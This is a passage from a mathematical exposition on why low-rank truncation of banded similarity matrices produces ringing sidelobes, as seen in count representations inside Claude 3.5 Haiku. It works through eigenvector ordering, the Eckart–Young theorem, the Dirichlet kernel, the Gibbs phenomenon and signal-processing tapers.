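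Szegő's theorem also doesn't cover eigenvectors. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein cite Gray for the claim that banded Toeplitz matrices and their circulant counterparts have the same eigenvectors in the limit, but the theorem they cite is about the distribution of eigenvalues. The slow eigenvectors remain different however large n gets. On a circle they come in pairs of waves that complete a whole number of cycles, while on a line they are single waves that can also end halfway through a cycle. Because the line lacks these pairs, a linear map can only approximately turn the code for each position into the code for the position a fixed distance along.

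### When the slowest waves come first

The order of the waves depends on the shape of f. If f falls steadily from θ = 0 to θ = π, then slower waves always have larger eigenvalues on the circle. For small θ,

f(θ) ≈ f(0) − θ² [s(1) + 4 s(2) + 9 s(3) + …].

If no similarity is negative, the bracket is positive, so f falls at first, though it can rise again at higher frequencies. The constant list still has the largest eigenvalue, because every cosine in f is at most 1.

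For example, with the seven-slot band and 150 values on a circle, the eigenvalue is 7 for the constant eigenvector, 6.95 for one cycle and 6.81 for two. It falls to 0.43 for 17 cycles and 0.24 for 18, but is 0.38 for 31. The first 35 eigenvectors are therefore in order of frequency, but waves with about 31 cycles come before those with 18. A code with five or six dimensions would not include eigenvectors this far down the order.

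If the band has smoother edges, the eigenvalues stay in order of frequency throughout. Suppose the similarities at lags 0 to 6 are 1, 0.857, 0.536, 0.238, 0.071, 0.013 and 0.001, which are the numbers 924, 792, 495, 220, 66, 12 and 1 from Pascal's triangle divided by 924. Neighbours are exactly as similar as in the seven-slot band, but f(θ) = 4.43 cos¹²(θ/2), which falls steadily to zero at θ = π.

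When some similarities are negative, a faster wave can have the largest eigenvalue. Let s(0) = 1, s(1) = 0.3 and s(2) = −0.2, with zeros at all larger lags. The bracket in the approximation is then 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so f rises as θ increases from zero. On a circle of 150 values, the constant has an eigenvalue of 1.2, while the wave with 28 cycles has the largest, 1.51. No eigenvalue is negative, so these similarities are a possible set of inner products.

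If we keep only the leading pair of eigenvectors of this matrix, the code repeats roughly every five values, so values five steps apart have a similarity of 0.91, while neighbours have 0.39. Truncation therefore yields slow waves only if they have the largest eigenvalues in the target matrix. They usually do when the target has positive similarities near the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but being banded is not enough to guarantee it.

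### Bands that widen

Haiku's band widens as the count grows, so its similarity matrix is not exactly Toeplitz and its eigenvectors are not fixed-frequency waves. They can still be ordered like waves: a theorem by Felix Gantmacher and Mark Krein gives conditions under which each eigenvector, taken in order of decreasing eigenvalue, changes sign one more time than the one before.

The theorem applies to strictly totally positive matrices, which are matrices whose minors are all positive. A minor is the determinant of a square table formed by selecting some rows and the same number of columns. For single entries, the condition requires every similarity to be positive. For two rows and two columns, it requires that matching the values in order give a larger product of similarities than matching them crosswise. Kushel (2013), in *Cone-theoretic generalization of total positivity*, states that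 all the eigenvalues of such a matrix are positive and distinct, and that the eigenvector with the k-th largest eigenvalue has exactly k − 1 sign changes.

The case k = 2 shows how this works. All the 2 × 2 minors of the original matrix form a new matrix. Its eigenvalues are the products of two different eigenvalues of the original, so the largest is λ₁λ₂. Its leading eigenvector has an entry x(i)y(j) − x(j)y(i) for each pair i < j, where x and y are the first and second eigenvectors of the original. Because all entries of the new matrix are positive, Perron's theorem implies all entries of this eigenvector have the same sign. Dividing by x(i)x(j), which is positive, shows that the ratio y/x either always rises or always falls along the line, so y changes sign only once. *Uniqueness of Extremizers and Convergence of the Euler-Lagrange Iteration* (2026) uses this argument for functions of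 a continuous variable.

A matrix with zeros outside a band can't be strictly totally positive. If we only require that no minor is negative, the theorem can fail. The matrix of separate directions meets this condition, but all its eigenvalues are equal. Pinkus (2010), in *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors*, describes an intermediate class, the oscillation matrices, to which the theorem does apply. An oscillation matrix has no negative minors, and some power of it is strictly totally positive. Gantmacher and Krein found a simpler test: a matrix with no negative minors is an oscillation matrix if it has no zero eigenvalue and the entries directly beside the diagonal are positive. *Multiple orthogonal polynomials associated with branched continued fractions* (2022) warns that some authors use "totally positive" only for the strict case.

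The band from Pascal's triangle passes this test, but the seven-slot band fails because some of its larger minors are negative. Multiplying matrices that each blend every value with one neighbour produces other bands that pass. *Spectral theory for Markov chains* (Branquinho, Foulquié-Moreno and Mañas, 2026) uses this construction for random processes. The amount of blending can vary along the line, so the band doesn't have to be uniform.

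The slow eigenvectors of a heat kernel stretch in proportion to the width of its band. Suppose heat passes more easily between high counts than between low ones. Where the links are four times as strong, heat spreads twice as far in the same time, so the band is twice as wide and the wavelengths of these eigenvectors are twice as long. The k-th eigenvector still has k − 1 sign changes.

The ordering survives rescaling as well. Cosine similarity divides each row and column by a positive number, which can't change the sign of a minor. But it does change where the eigenvectors are large. For example, take four counts with ones on the diagonal and similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 between successive neighbours:

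| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.22, 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 0.67, 0.50, −0.22, −0.50 | 1 |
| 0.78 | 0.67, −0.50, −0.22, 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.33 | 0.22, −0.50, 0.67, −0.50 | 3 |

The leading eigenvector is no longer symmetric and has larger entries at the higher counts, which are similar to more of their neighbours. If the range is long and the dilation is strong, the first few eigenvectors could be concentrated at the wide end of the band, and a truncated code would then represent low counts poorly.

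Adding the same amount to every diagonal entry does not change the eigenvectors. This addition occurs when each vector also has its own component, orthogonal to everything else. *Matrices with totally positive powers and their generalizations* (2013) covers this case and shows that the sign-change pattern also holds for matrices with some negative minors, provided their high powers are strictly totally positive.

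The theorem applies to the target matrix but not directly to the similarities measured in Haiku, because ringing and subtracting the mean each make some of those similarities negative. It still limits what truncation can produce. Kushel also states that any combination of the first p eigenvectors has at most p − 1 sign changes. Each row of a matrix truncated to six dimensions is a combination of the first six eigenvectors, so its similarities can change sign at most five times across the whole range of counts.

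## What happens when the matrix is cut to low rank

A banded code for 150 values needs many more dimensions than the six that hold most of the variance of Haiku's count averages. Truncation gives the closest matrix with fewer dimensions, and we can calculate its similarities exactly. These similarities have a wide central peak with oscillations on either side.

### How many dimensions a band needs

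Suppose that 150 values lie on a circle and that similarity falls in a straight line from 1 at lag 0 to zero at lag 10, where it stays. Values ten apart are orthogonal, so 15 evenly spaced values are all at right angles to one another and need at least 15 dimensions. We can raise this figure by also using the similarities inside the band. For any symmetric matrix with a nonzero entry,

rank ≥ (trace)² / (sum of squared entries),

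where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.

To prove this, let r be the rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, and their squares add up to the sum of squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of r numbers is at most r times the sum of their squares. So (trace)² is at most r times the sum of squared entries, and dividing by that sum gives the bound. Equality holds only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

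In the example, the trace is 150. The squared entries in each row add up to 1 + 2(0.81 + 0.64 + … + 0.01) = 6.7, or 1,005 for the whole matrix. The rank is therefore at least 150²/1,005 ≈ 22.4, so the code needs at least 23 dimensions. The bound is also 23 if the values lie on a line, where rows near the ends lose a few entries.

The true rank on the circle is 141, because nine of the 150 eigenvalues are zero. The ratio, also known as the stable rank, is still useful for measured matrices. *Computing a lower bound on matrix rank* explains that a tiny change in the entries can make the rank jump but hardly affects the stable rank. Its example is a matrix of rank 5 with a stable rank of 2.5.

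A model might not need exact zeros outside the band. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, uses the same proof to show that n unit vectors whose pairwise similarities are at most ε in absolute value need at least n/(1 + (n − 1)ε²) dimensions. For the 15 evenly spaced values to fit in five dimensions, ε must be at least about 0.38, so any five-dimensional code must give at least one pair of them a similarity that large, either positive or negative.

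We can also rearrange the inequality to limit how many vectors fit in d dimensions, as *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) does. If all their similarities stay within ε of zero, and ε is below 1/√d, there can be at most d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²) vectors. For example, six dimensions can hold at most seven vectors when ε is 0.2.

Allowing small errors helps more in higher dimensions. For a fixed error tolerance ε, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of n, so a model with hundreds of spare dimensions could approximate a band with small errors everywhere.

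The bounds don't determine the sign of the errors. For example, vectors that all lie on a single ray satisfy the bounds, and all their similarities equal 1. To explain the negative similarities, we need to find the low-rank matrix closest to the band.

### The closest matrix of a given rank

Keeping only the k largest eigenvalues of a similarity matrix and their eigenvectors gives the matrix of rank k or less with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. The error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues. Erhard Schmidt proved a version of this result, now called the Eckart–Young theorem, for integral operators in 1907, and Carl Eckart and Gale Young rediscovered it for matrices in 1936.

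The proof for a similarity matrix X starts with the columns of any rank-k approximation, which lie in some k-dimensional subspace. The closest point in that subspace to each column of X is the column's projection, so we can replace the approximation's columns with these projections without increasing the error. We then need to find the subspace whose projections give the smallest error.

Let p_i be the squared length of the projection of the i-th unit eigenvector onto the subspace. The projected columns have a total squared length of

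p₁λ₁² + p₂λ₂² + … + p_nλ_n².

Each p_i is between 0 and 1, and they add up to k. The total is therefore largest when p_i is 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the others, that is, when the subspace is the span of the top k eigenvectors.

Truncating the matrix to rank k keeps only the vector coordinates that come from the top k eigenvectors. The inner products of the shortened vectors are exactly the entries of the truncated matrix. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same operation as projecting the full vectors onto the top k eigenvectors.

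The best approximation is unique only if the last eigenvalue kept is larger than the first one dropped. On a circle, a cut at rank 6 usually splits a sine–cosine pair. Any wave from the pair is equally good to keep, and the resulting similarities depend on position as well as lag. Ranks 5 and 7 avoid this problem. On a line, the waves usually have different eigenvalues, so rank 6 poses no special problem.

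The theorem weights errors at all pairs of values equally. But for a language model trained to predict text, confusing counts 42 and 43 may affect predictions more than a stray similarity between 42 and 110. With unequal weights, the best approximation generally isn't a truncation, and there is no general formula for it. Truncation is therefore a benchmark for what a model could do, and we need separate evidence that training produces something similar.

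### Five values in a row

The smallest useful example has five values on a line. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, ½ to its immediate neighbours and 0 to the others. The trace bound is 25/7, or about 3.6, so three dimensions are too few. The eigenvectors of this tridiagonal matrix are sine waves, with eigenvalues of 1.87, 1.50, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.13.

The first row of the matrix, which holds the similarities of value 1 to all five values, is a sum of one contribution from each wave:

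| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 0.156 | 0.269 | 0.311 | 0.269 | 0.156 |
| Wave 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Wave 3 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| **Sum at rank 3** | **0.864** | **0.644** | **−0.022** | **−0.106** | **0.114** |
| Wave 4 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Wave 5 | 0.011 | −0.019 | 0.022 | −0.019 | 0.011 |
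| **Sum at rank 5** | **1** | **0.5** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

At rank 3, similarity falls below zero and then rises to 0.11 at the far end. The zeros in the original row came from all five waves cancelling each other, and without waves 4 and 5 that cancellation is incomplete.

With only three coordinates, the vectors for the values no longer all have length one. When they are rescaled to length one, the first row of the matrix becomes 1, 0.76, −0.02, −0.12 and 0.13, so the ringing is slightly stronger in cosine similarity. The approximation is very good in terms of squared error, which truncation minimises, because the two dropped waves account for only 3.8% of the matrix's sum of squares.

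With two waves, the first row is 0.53, 0.64, 0.31, −0.11 and −0.22. Similarity becomes negative but does not rise again, so there is no ringing. With four waves, the row is close to the target, and no entry outside the band exceeds 0.03 in size. Ringing is strongest at an intermediate rank, where there are enough waves for similarity to rise again but too few for them to cancel outside the band.

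### 150 values on a circle

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate truncation with a circle, which has no ends to complicate the result. They start from 150 unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to those further away, and keep the top five eigenvectors. Their plot of the resulting similarity matrix shows a wider diagonal band with stripes alongside it.

The triangular band that reaches zero at lag 10 gives concrete numbers for the same construction. Its largest eigenvalue is 10, for the constant wave. The pair with one cycle around the circle has an eigenvalue of 9.86, and the pair with two cycles has 9.43. Let φ be the angle between two values, which is 2.4 degrees per step. The similarity at rank 5 is then

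(10 + 19.71 cos φ + 18.87 cos 2φ)/150.

At lag 0 this equals 0.32, so the truncated vectors keep 32% of their original squared length. All of them shrink equally, and dividing by 0.324 restores them to length one:

| Lag | Target | Rank 5 | Rank 5, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
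| 44 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The rescaled similarity crosses zero just after lag 30, reaches its lowest point near lag 44, and is positive again on the far side of the circle. These values nearly match those of the five-dimensional curve introduced at the start, which weighted the constant and the two pairs equally, because the three eigenvalues here are so close that the weights hardly differ.

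Even the best rank-5 approximation misses 53% of the target's sum of squares, and values ten apart, which should be orthogonal, have a cosine similarity of 0.84. The ringing therefore departs less from the target than the widening of the peak does.

The ringing is not a side effect of rescaling the vectors after the cut, because it also appears when we require them to have length one from the start. The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't impose this requirement. With it, the best five-dimensional code uses the same five waves, but we add 20.3 to each of the five eigenvalues instead of multiplying them by a common factor. This makes the weights even more equal and deepens the trough from −0.236 to −0.245.

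Gurnee and colleagues also plot the truncated circle along three eigenvectors, where the curve ripples. For a band of positive similarities, the top eigenvector is constant and the next two trace a flat circle. The curve therefore ripples in three dimensions only if the constant eigenvector is left out, as it is in PCA, so that the third eigenvector is a wave with two cycles.

### The Dirichlet kernel

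The shape of the sidelobes comes from the cut itself. A spike at a single lag contains all the waves in equal strength. If we keep only the constant and the waves with up to M cycles around a circle of n values, k = 2M + 1 waves remain, and their sum is the Dirichlet kernel:

D(d) = 1 + 2 cos(2πd/n) + … + 2 cos(2πMd/n) = sin(πkd/n) / sin(πd/n).

Multiplying the sum of cosines by sin(πd/n) makes neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves the formula on the right.

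We can think of any similarity function as a row of spikes, one at each lag. Truncation replaces every spike with a copy of the kernel, centred on the same lag and multiplied by the spike's height, and adds up the copies:

s_k(d) = (1/n) Σ s(j) D(d − j), summed over all lags j.

This operation is a convolution. The triangular band has 19 spikes, at lags from −9 to 9, and each contributes a copy of the kernel shifted by its lag. At rank 5 the kernel first reaches zero at lag 150/5 = 30, so copies shifted by nine lags or less nearly coincide, and their sum looks like a single kernel.

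The kernel peaks at k and crosses zero at every nonzero multiple of n/k. The main lobe therefore spans 2n/k lags, and k − 2 sidelobes, alternately negative and positive, fill the rest of the circle. At rank 5, the three sidelobes are a trough on each side of the peak and a positive lobe opposite it. At rank 3, the only sidelobe is a trough opposite the peak, so similarity falls steadily with distance from the peak. Ringing on a circle therefore requires at least five dimensions if the constant is one of them.

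Engineers know the same kernel from analysing short recordings. There the cut is in time and the sidelobes are in frequency, so the number of samples corresponds to k. Smith, in *Rectangular Window*, puts the first sidelobe 13 decibels below the main peak, a ratio of about 0.22, and notes that its height doesn't depend on the number of samples. Later sidelobes fall by about 6 decibels, or half, each time the distance from the main peak doubles. The lecture slides *DSP2 slides 06 spectrale analyse* give a rule of thumb of 2/(3π), or 0.21, for the first sidelobe's ratio, which is roughly the kernel's height midway between its first two zeros.

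The exact depth of the first trough is −0.25 at rank 5 and approaches −0.217 as the rank grows. These figures apply to a target so narrow that it is effectively one spike. For wider bands, the trough also depends on how the band compares with the main lobe. The table shows the first trough after rescaling, for 150 values on a circle:

| Rank | Very narrow band | Band reaching zero at lag 10 | Band reaching zero at lag 20 |
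|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| 7 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| 21 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

When the band is about as wide as the kernel's lobes, the shifted copies no longer line up, and the positive lobes of some fill the troughs of others. The eigenvalues are consistent with this, since at rank 21 the last pair kept for the band of width 10 has an eigenvalue of only 1.7, compared with 10 for the constant eigenvector, so the cut removes little.

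From earlier to later layers in Haiku, the peak narrows and the rings grow. The table shows two ways the peak can narrow. If the target narrows while the rank stays the same, the trough deepens, as in Haiku. If the rank rises above 5 while the target stays the same, the trough becomes shallower. Haiku's pattern therefore suggests that later layers represent a narrower target without a matching increase in dimensions. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that starts with too few dimensions to have rings, because the first extra waves create them.

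On a line, a mirror image complicates the kernel. Take the cosine waves that belong to the path graph, and keep the K slowest with equal weight. The similarity between counts i and j is then proportional to

D(i − j) + D(i + j − 1),

where D now includes waves with whole and half cycles over the range. The first term depends only on the lag. The second acts like a reflection of count i beyond the end of the line. It is small near the middle but as large as the first term at the ends, so the sidelobes there can differ in height from those in the middle, even with an evenly spaced code. For the sine waves in the example with five values, the reflection enters with a minus sign.

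With six such waves and 150 counts, the first term reaches zero near lag 27 and its lowest point near lag 39. This is a rough guide to where Haiku's troughs would lie if its six main components had equal weight and the band didn't widen. Dilation would move the troughs closer to the peak for low counts and farther from it for high ones.

### The Gibbs phenomenon

Gurnee and colleagues give the Gibbs phenomenon as an example when they introduce the term ringing. If we use the first N waves of a Fourier series to approximate a function that jumps from one value to another, the sum overshoots on both sides of the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't make it disappear.

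The standard example is a sawtooth that equals (π − x)/2 between 0 and 2π and then repeats. At x = 0 it jumps from −1.57 to 1.57. Its Fourier series is sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 and so on, and the partial sums reach about 1.85 just after the jump, however many terms we add. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gibbs phenomenon*, the overshoot at each end is about 8.95% of the jump.

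The 9% overshoot and the 22% sidelobe both come from the Dirichlet kernel. Near a jump, the partial sum is a running total of the kernel's area. The sidelobes have a negative combined area, so the main lobe's area is about 18% larger than the kernel's total area. The running total peaks at the end of the main lobe, when the sidelobes on only one side have been included, so it exceeds its final value by half of the 18%, or 9%. The 22% figure is the depth of the sidelobe itself and applies when the function has a narrow spike instead of a jump.

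Henry Wilbraham described the overshoot in 1848. He studied the series cos x − (cos 3x)/3 + (cos 5x)/5 − ..., whose sum alternates between two flat levels, and gave the correct height of the overshoot. His paper attracted little attention. Fifty years later, the physicist Albert Michelson and the mathematician Augustus Love argued in *Nature* about how such series behave at a jump. *Gibbs Phenomenon History* dates Love's first reply to 13 October 1898 and J. Willard Gibbs's first letter to 29 December.

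Gibbs missed the overshoot in that letter. He corrected himself on 27 April 1899, without giving a proof, by distinguishing the limit of the graphs, which includes the overshoot, from the graph of the limit, which doesn't. Maxime Bôcher proved the general result in 1906 and named it after Gibbs, unaware of Wilbraham's paper. Carslaw (1925) corrected the history in *A Historical Note on Gibbs' Phenomenon in Fourier's Series and Integrals*, after repeating the mistake in his own textbook. He added that Paul du Bois-Reymond would have found the phenomenon in 1874 if he had not made a mistake about the values that one integral can take.

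### Why a similarity function has no fixed overshoot

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states that, for functions of bounded variation, the Gibbs phenomenon occurs at jumps and nowhere else. All the bands considered here have bounded variation. A similarity function can't have such a jump if neighbouring values become more and more similar as the spacing between them shrinks.

Suppose the similarities form a band with a sharp edge, equal to 1 up to lag 5 and 0 from lag 6 onwards. Unit vectors with a similarity of 1 are identical, so the vector for 5 is identical to the vectors for 0 and 6. The vectors for 0 and 6 must then be identical to each other, but the band requires them to be orthogonal. So no set of vectors has these similarities, in any number of dimensions.

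A similar limit applies to less extreme edges. If a, b and c are unit vectors, then a·c and b·c can differ by at most the distance between a and b, which is √(2 − 2a·b). When neighbours have a similarity of 0.9, moving one step can change the similarity to any third value by at most 0.45. When they have a similarity of 0.999, the limit is 0.045. On a continuous circle, where neighbours can be as close together as we like, the limit falls to zero and the similarity function has to be continuous.

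The Fourier coefficients lead to the same conclusion and also limit the error at each rank. They are the eigenvalues divided by n, so none of them is negative, and their sum is s(0) = 1. Every cosine is between −1 and 1, so the waves we drop can't change the similarity at any lag by more than the sum of their coefficients. This gives

|s(d) − s_k(d)| ≤ 1 − s_k(0)

for every lag at once. Before rescaling, the maximum error for the band of width 10 is 0.68 at rank 5 and 0.12 at rank 21.

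A continuous circle has infinitely many waves, but their coefficients still add up to 1, so the sum of the dropped ones approaches zero as the rank grows. The error at every lag shrinks at least as fast as that sum. This is called uniform convergence, and it rules out an overshoot that keeps a fixed height as the rank grows. For a triangular band, the coefficients fall roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, and for bands with smoother edges they fall faster.

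For the very narrow band, the first trough stays near −0.22 at every high rank in the table, but that height is relative to the peak, which is only k/n before rescaling when each value has its own direction. On a continuous circle, such a code would have a similarity of 1 at lag zero and 0 everywhere else, and the Fourier coefficients of this isolated spike are all zero. For a band of any positive width, the trough eventually shrinks once the main lobe becomes narrower than the band.

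The ringing has the same mechanism as the Gibbs phenomenon, a sharp cut in frequency and a kernel with negative lobes, but the rings have no characteristic height. Truncating a triangular band on a circle can produce a first trough anywhere from about −0.25 to almost zero, depending on the number of dimensions and the width of the target. We need to know both before we can use a measured ring height to test the explanation.

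## How the sidelobes can be reduced and what that costs

Truncating a narrow band to a few dimensions gives the slow waves nearly equal weights and the remaining waves no weight. Weighting the same few waves differently can make the sidelobes much smaller, or keep them from ever being negative, but it widens the central peak.

### Two codes with the same five waves

The five-dimensional curve for 150 counts on a circle gives equal weights to the waves of frequency 0, 1 and 2. The similarity between two values first reaches zero when they are 72 degrees apart, then falls to −0.25 and rises back to 0.20 at 180 degrees.

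Now keep the constant as it is, multiply the weight of frequency 1 by 2/3 and multiply the weight of frequency 2 by 1/3. These are Fejér weights, named after the mathematician Lipót Fejér. After scaling the vectors to length one, the similarity is

(3 + 4 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/9 = (1 + 2 cos φ)²/9.

This similarity is a square, so it is never negative. It first reaches zero at 120 degrees, then rises to 0.11 at 180 degrees. Both codes have five dimensions, so low rank alone doesn't force any similarity below zero.

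Fejér's weights come from averaging the partial sums of a Fourier series. Harris (1978) explains in *On the Use of Windows for Harmonic Analysis* that Fejér noticed these sums oscillate and that their average is smoother. Here there are three partial sums, which stop at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. The constant appears in all three, frequency 1 in two and frequency 2 in one, so the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

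Reducing the sidelobes with Fejér weights also makes the peak blunter. With 150 values on the circle, similarity falls to one half at lag 18 with equal weights and at lag 23 with Fejér weights. The angle between neighbouring vectors shrinks from 3.4 to 2.8 degrees, so noise can more easily cause one to be mistaken for another. If the target is the triangular band that reaches zero at lag 10, the squared error is 29% larger with Fejér weights than with equal weights.

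Halving the weight of frequency 2 again, to 1/6, also removes the small rise at the far side. The similarity is then cos⁴(φ/2), which falls steadily from 1 to 0 over half a turn. But it reaches one half only at lag 27, and neighbouring vectors are 2.4 degrees apart, no more than on a flat circle.

Any code without negative similarities has a minimum average similarity. In the example, cos φ and cos 2φ both average to zero over the angles 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so the average similarity over these angles equals the constant's share of the total weight. The similarity at 0 degrees is 1, so if the other two are not negative, the constant's share is at least 1/3. With waves up to frequency m, the same argument with m + 1 equally spaced angles gives a minimum of 1/(m + 1). Equal weights give the constant a share of only 1/(2m + 1), or 1/5 in the example.

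The constant term's share equals the average similarity over the whole circle, and subtracting the mean vector removes it. The Fejér code then has a similarity of −0.5 at 120 degrees and −0.33 at 180 degrees.

### How often similarity can be zero

A sum of waves with frequencies up to m has at most 2m zeros per turn, unless it is zero everywhere. To see why, let z = e^(iφ), so that 2 cos jφ = z^j + z^(−j). Multiplying the sum by z^m gives a polynomial in z of degree at most 2m, which has at most 2m roots. Each angle with zero similarity corresponds to one of these roots.

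For a code with frequencies 0, 1 and 2, the similarity has at most four zeros per turn, counting repeated zeros. With equal weights, the four zeros are at different angles, and the similarity changes sign at each one. With Fejér weights, the similarity has double zeros at 120 and 240 degrees, where it touches zero without changing sign. The function cos⁴(φ/2) has all four zeros at 180 degrees.

With only a few slow waves, we can choose how large the similarities outside the peak are and whether they are negative, but no choice of weights can make more than a few of them zero. The triangular band is zero at 131 of the 150 lags, from 10 to 140, so an exact code for it has to include waves with at least 66 cycles.

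The same limit applies to codes that people design. *Orientation covariant aggregation of local descriptors with embeddings* (2014) describes an image-search method in which the similarity between two images' vectors depends on how far one image is rotated. The method uses 1 + 2N dimensions for each component of the image description. The similarity is a sum of waves up to frequency N, so it can be zero for at most 2N rotations.

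### Spectral leakage

Engineers face the same problem, which they call spectral leakage, when they measure the frequencies in a short recording. The standard analysis compares the recording with waves that complete a whole number of cycles in it. A pure tone that completes 10 cycles matches only one of these waves, but a tone that completes 10.5 cycles partly matches all of them.

Harris explains leakage by imagining the recording repeated end to end. If the tone completes 10.5 cycles in the recording, there is a jump where the end meets the beginning, and reproducing that jump takes waves of every frequency. Equivalently, we can treat the recording as an endless tone multiplied by a function that is 1 during the recording and 0 outside it. The spectrum of this on–off function is the Dirichlet kernel, and multiplying by the tone centers the kernel on the tone's frequency.

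The recording and the code correspond as follows:

| | Short recording | Code with few waves |
|---|---|---|
| What is cut | time | frequency |
| Where the sidelobes appear | frequency | lag |
| What sets the width of the peak | number of samples | number of waves |
| What a taper reduces | samples near the ends | weights of the fastest waves |

Leakage matters most when an engineer looks for a weak tone near a strong one, because the strong tone's sidelobes can hide the weak one. To reduce leakage, engineers usually fade the recording in and out, which removes the jump. The fading function is called a taper or a window.

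### The main tapers

Suppose a code uses waves up to frequency M. The Fejér weight of frequency j is then 1 − j/(M + 1), which falls linearly with j and reaches zero at j = M + 1.

The Lanczos sigma factors come from replacing the similarity at each angle with its average over an interval of 360/(M + 1) degrees, which is one cycle of the first wave beyond the cut. This smoothing shrinks each wave, multiplying the amplitude at frequency j by sin(x)/x, where x = πj/(M + 1). Harris lists this shape under the name Riemann window.

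Hann weights follow a cosine curve, (1 + cos(πj/(M + 1)))/2. Harris shows that the resulting similarity function is the sum of three Dirichlet kernels, one in the centre and one at half its height on each side. The sidelobes of the outer two have the opposite sign to those of the central one, so they largely cancel.

Dolph–Chebyshev weights come from antenna design, where engineers wanted a narrow beam with little radiation to the sides. For any chosen sidelobe height, these weights give the narrowest possible main lobe, and all the sidelobes have that height.

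Slepian sequences concentrate as much of the squared similarity as possible within a chosen distance of the peak. David Slepian, Henry Pollak and Henry Landau solved the corresponding problem for signals. The exact weights are awkward to compute, so engineers often use James Kaiser's approximation, which is based on Bessel functions.

The next table compares the tapers for codes with many waves. The figures come from Harris, except for the Hann and Lanczos rows, which are calculated from the formulas for their weights. Width is the full width of the peak at half its height, in units of n/k lags. Here n is the number of values and k is the number of waves, counting a sine and a cosine as two waves. With 150 values and 21 waves, one unit is about 7 lags.

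| Taper | Width at half height | Highest sidelobe, in decibels | As a fraction of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1.21 | −13 | 0.22 |
| Lanczos | 1.74 | −26 | 0.05 |
| Fejér | 1.78 | −27 | 0.05 |
| Dolph–Chebyshev, set to −50 | 1.85 | −50 | 0.003 |
| Kaiser's approximation to Slepian, α = 2 | 1.99 | −46 | 0.005 |
| Hann | 2.00 | −32 | 0.03 |

All the tapers widen the peak by 44% to 65%, but their sidelobe heights differ by a factor of more than ten. Harris considers the Fejér weights inefficient because their zeros come in pairs at the same place. Placing zeros between the existing ones would reduce the sidelobes more, but it would also make the similarity slightly negative.

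How quickly the sidelobes shrink away from the peak matters as well as the height of the highest one. Each time the distance from the peak doubles, the sidelobes shrink to a half with equal weights, a quarter with Fejér weights, and an eighth with Hann weights, which reach zero more smoothly. With Dolph–Chebyshev weights, the sidelobes stay the same height.

For a code with only five dimensions, we can calculate the similarities exactly. The next table gives the weights relative to the constant's weight. The Dolph–Chebyshev weights limit the sidelobes to 0.05, and the Slepian weights concentrate the similarity within 90 degrees of the peak. The half-height column is for 150 values on a circle.

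| Weights | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Lag at half height | First zero | Lowest value | Value at half a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 18 | 72° | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Lanczos | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22 | 97° | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Dolph–Chebyshev | 0.79 | 0.37 | 23 | 101° | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slepian | 0.78 | 0.33 | 23 | 106° | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Fejér | 0.67 | 0.33 | 23 | 120° | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hann | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25 | 120° | −0.02 | 0 |

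The Slepian weights place 99.8% of the squared similarity within 90 degrees of the peak, compared with 92.4% for equal weights.

### Shorter directions for faster waves

Coordinates scale with the square root of the eigenvalue, so a taper shortens the vectors along the directions of the fastest waves. With Fejér weights in five dimensions, the coordinates for frequency 1 shrink to 82% of their length relative to the constant, and those for frequency 2 to 58%.

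Those fast waves separate neighbouring counts. If every direction carries the same amount of noise, reducing their amplitude makes it harder to tell a count of 42 from 43. A model could restore the narrow peak by adding dimensions. For example, a Fejér code needs nine dimensions to have its first zero at 72 degrees, while a code with equal weights needs only five.

Whether a taper is worthwhile depends on how later layers use the similarities. Gurnee and colleagues found that the inner products in the attention heads that compare character counts with line widths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also show ringing. They argue that the ringing does little harm because of the softmax, which turns attention scores into shares of attention. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a moderately high score gets very little attention compared with the highest one.

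Suppose a head multiplies the cosine similarities by 10 before the softmax. With equal weights in five dimensions, a value on the far side of the circle has a similarity of 0.20 and gets 0.03% as much attention as an exact match. A value ten lags away has a similarity of 0.83 and gets 19% as much. Fejér weights reduce the figure for the far-side value to 0.01% but raise the figure for the nearer value to 33%. The taper therefore makes this head worse at separating nearby values, and the far-side attention it removes was already negligible. A layer that adds up similarities without a softmax would be more sensitive to the sidelobes.

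### Codes with chosen phases

Researchers who build vector codes by hand can choose the weights directly. In fractional power encoding, which Tony Plate introduced in the 1990s, the designer draws a random angle φ_j, called a phase, for each coordinate. Coordinate j of the code for a number x is the complex number e^(iφ_j x), so each coordinate rotates at its own constant speed as x grows.

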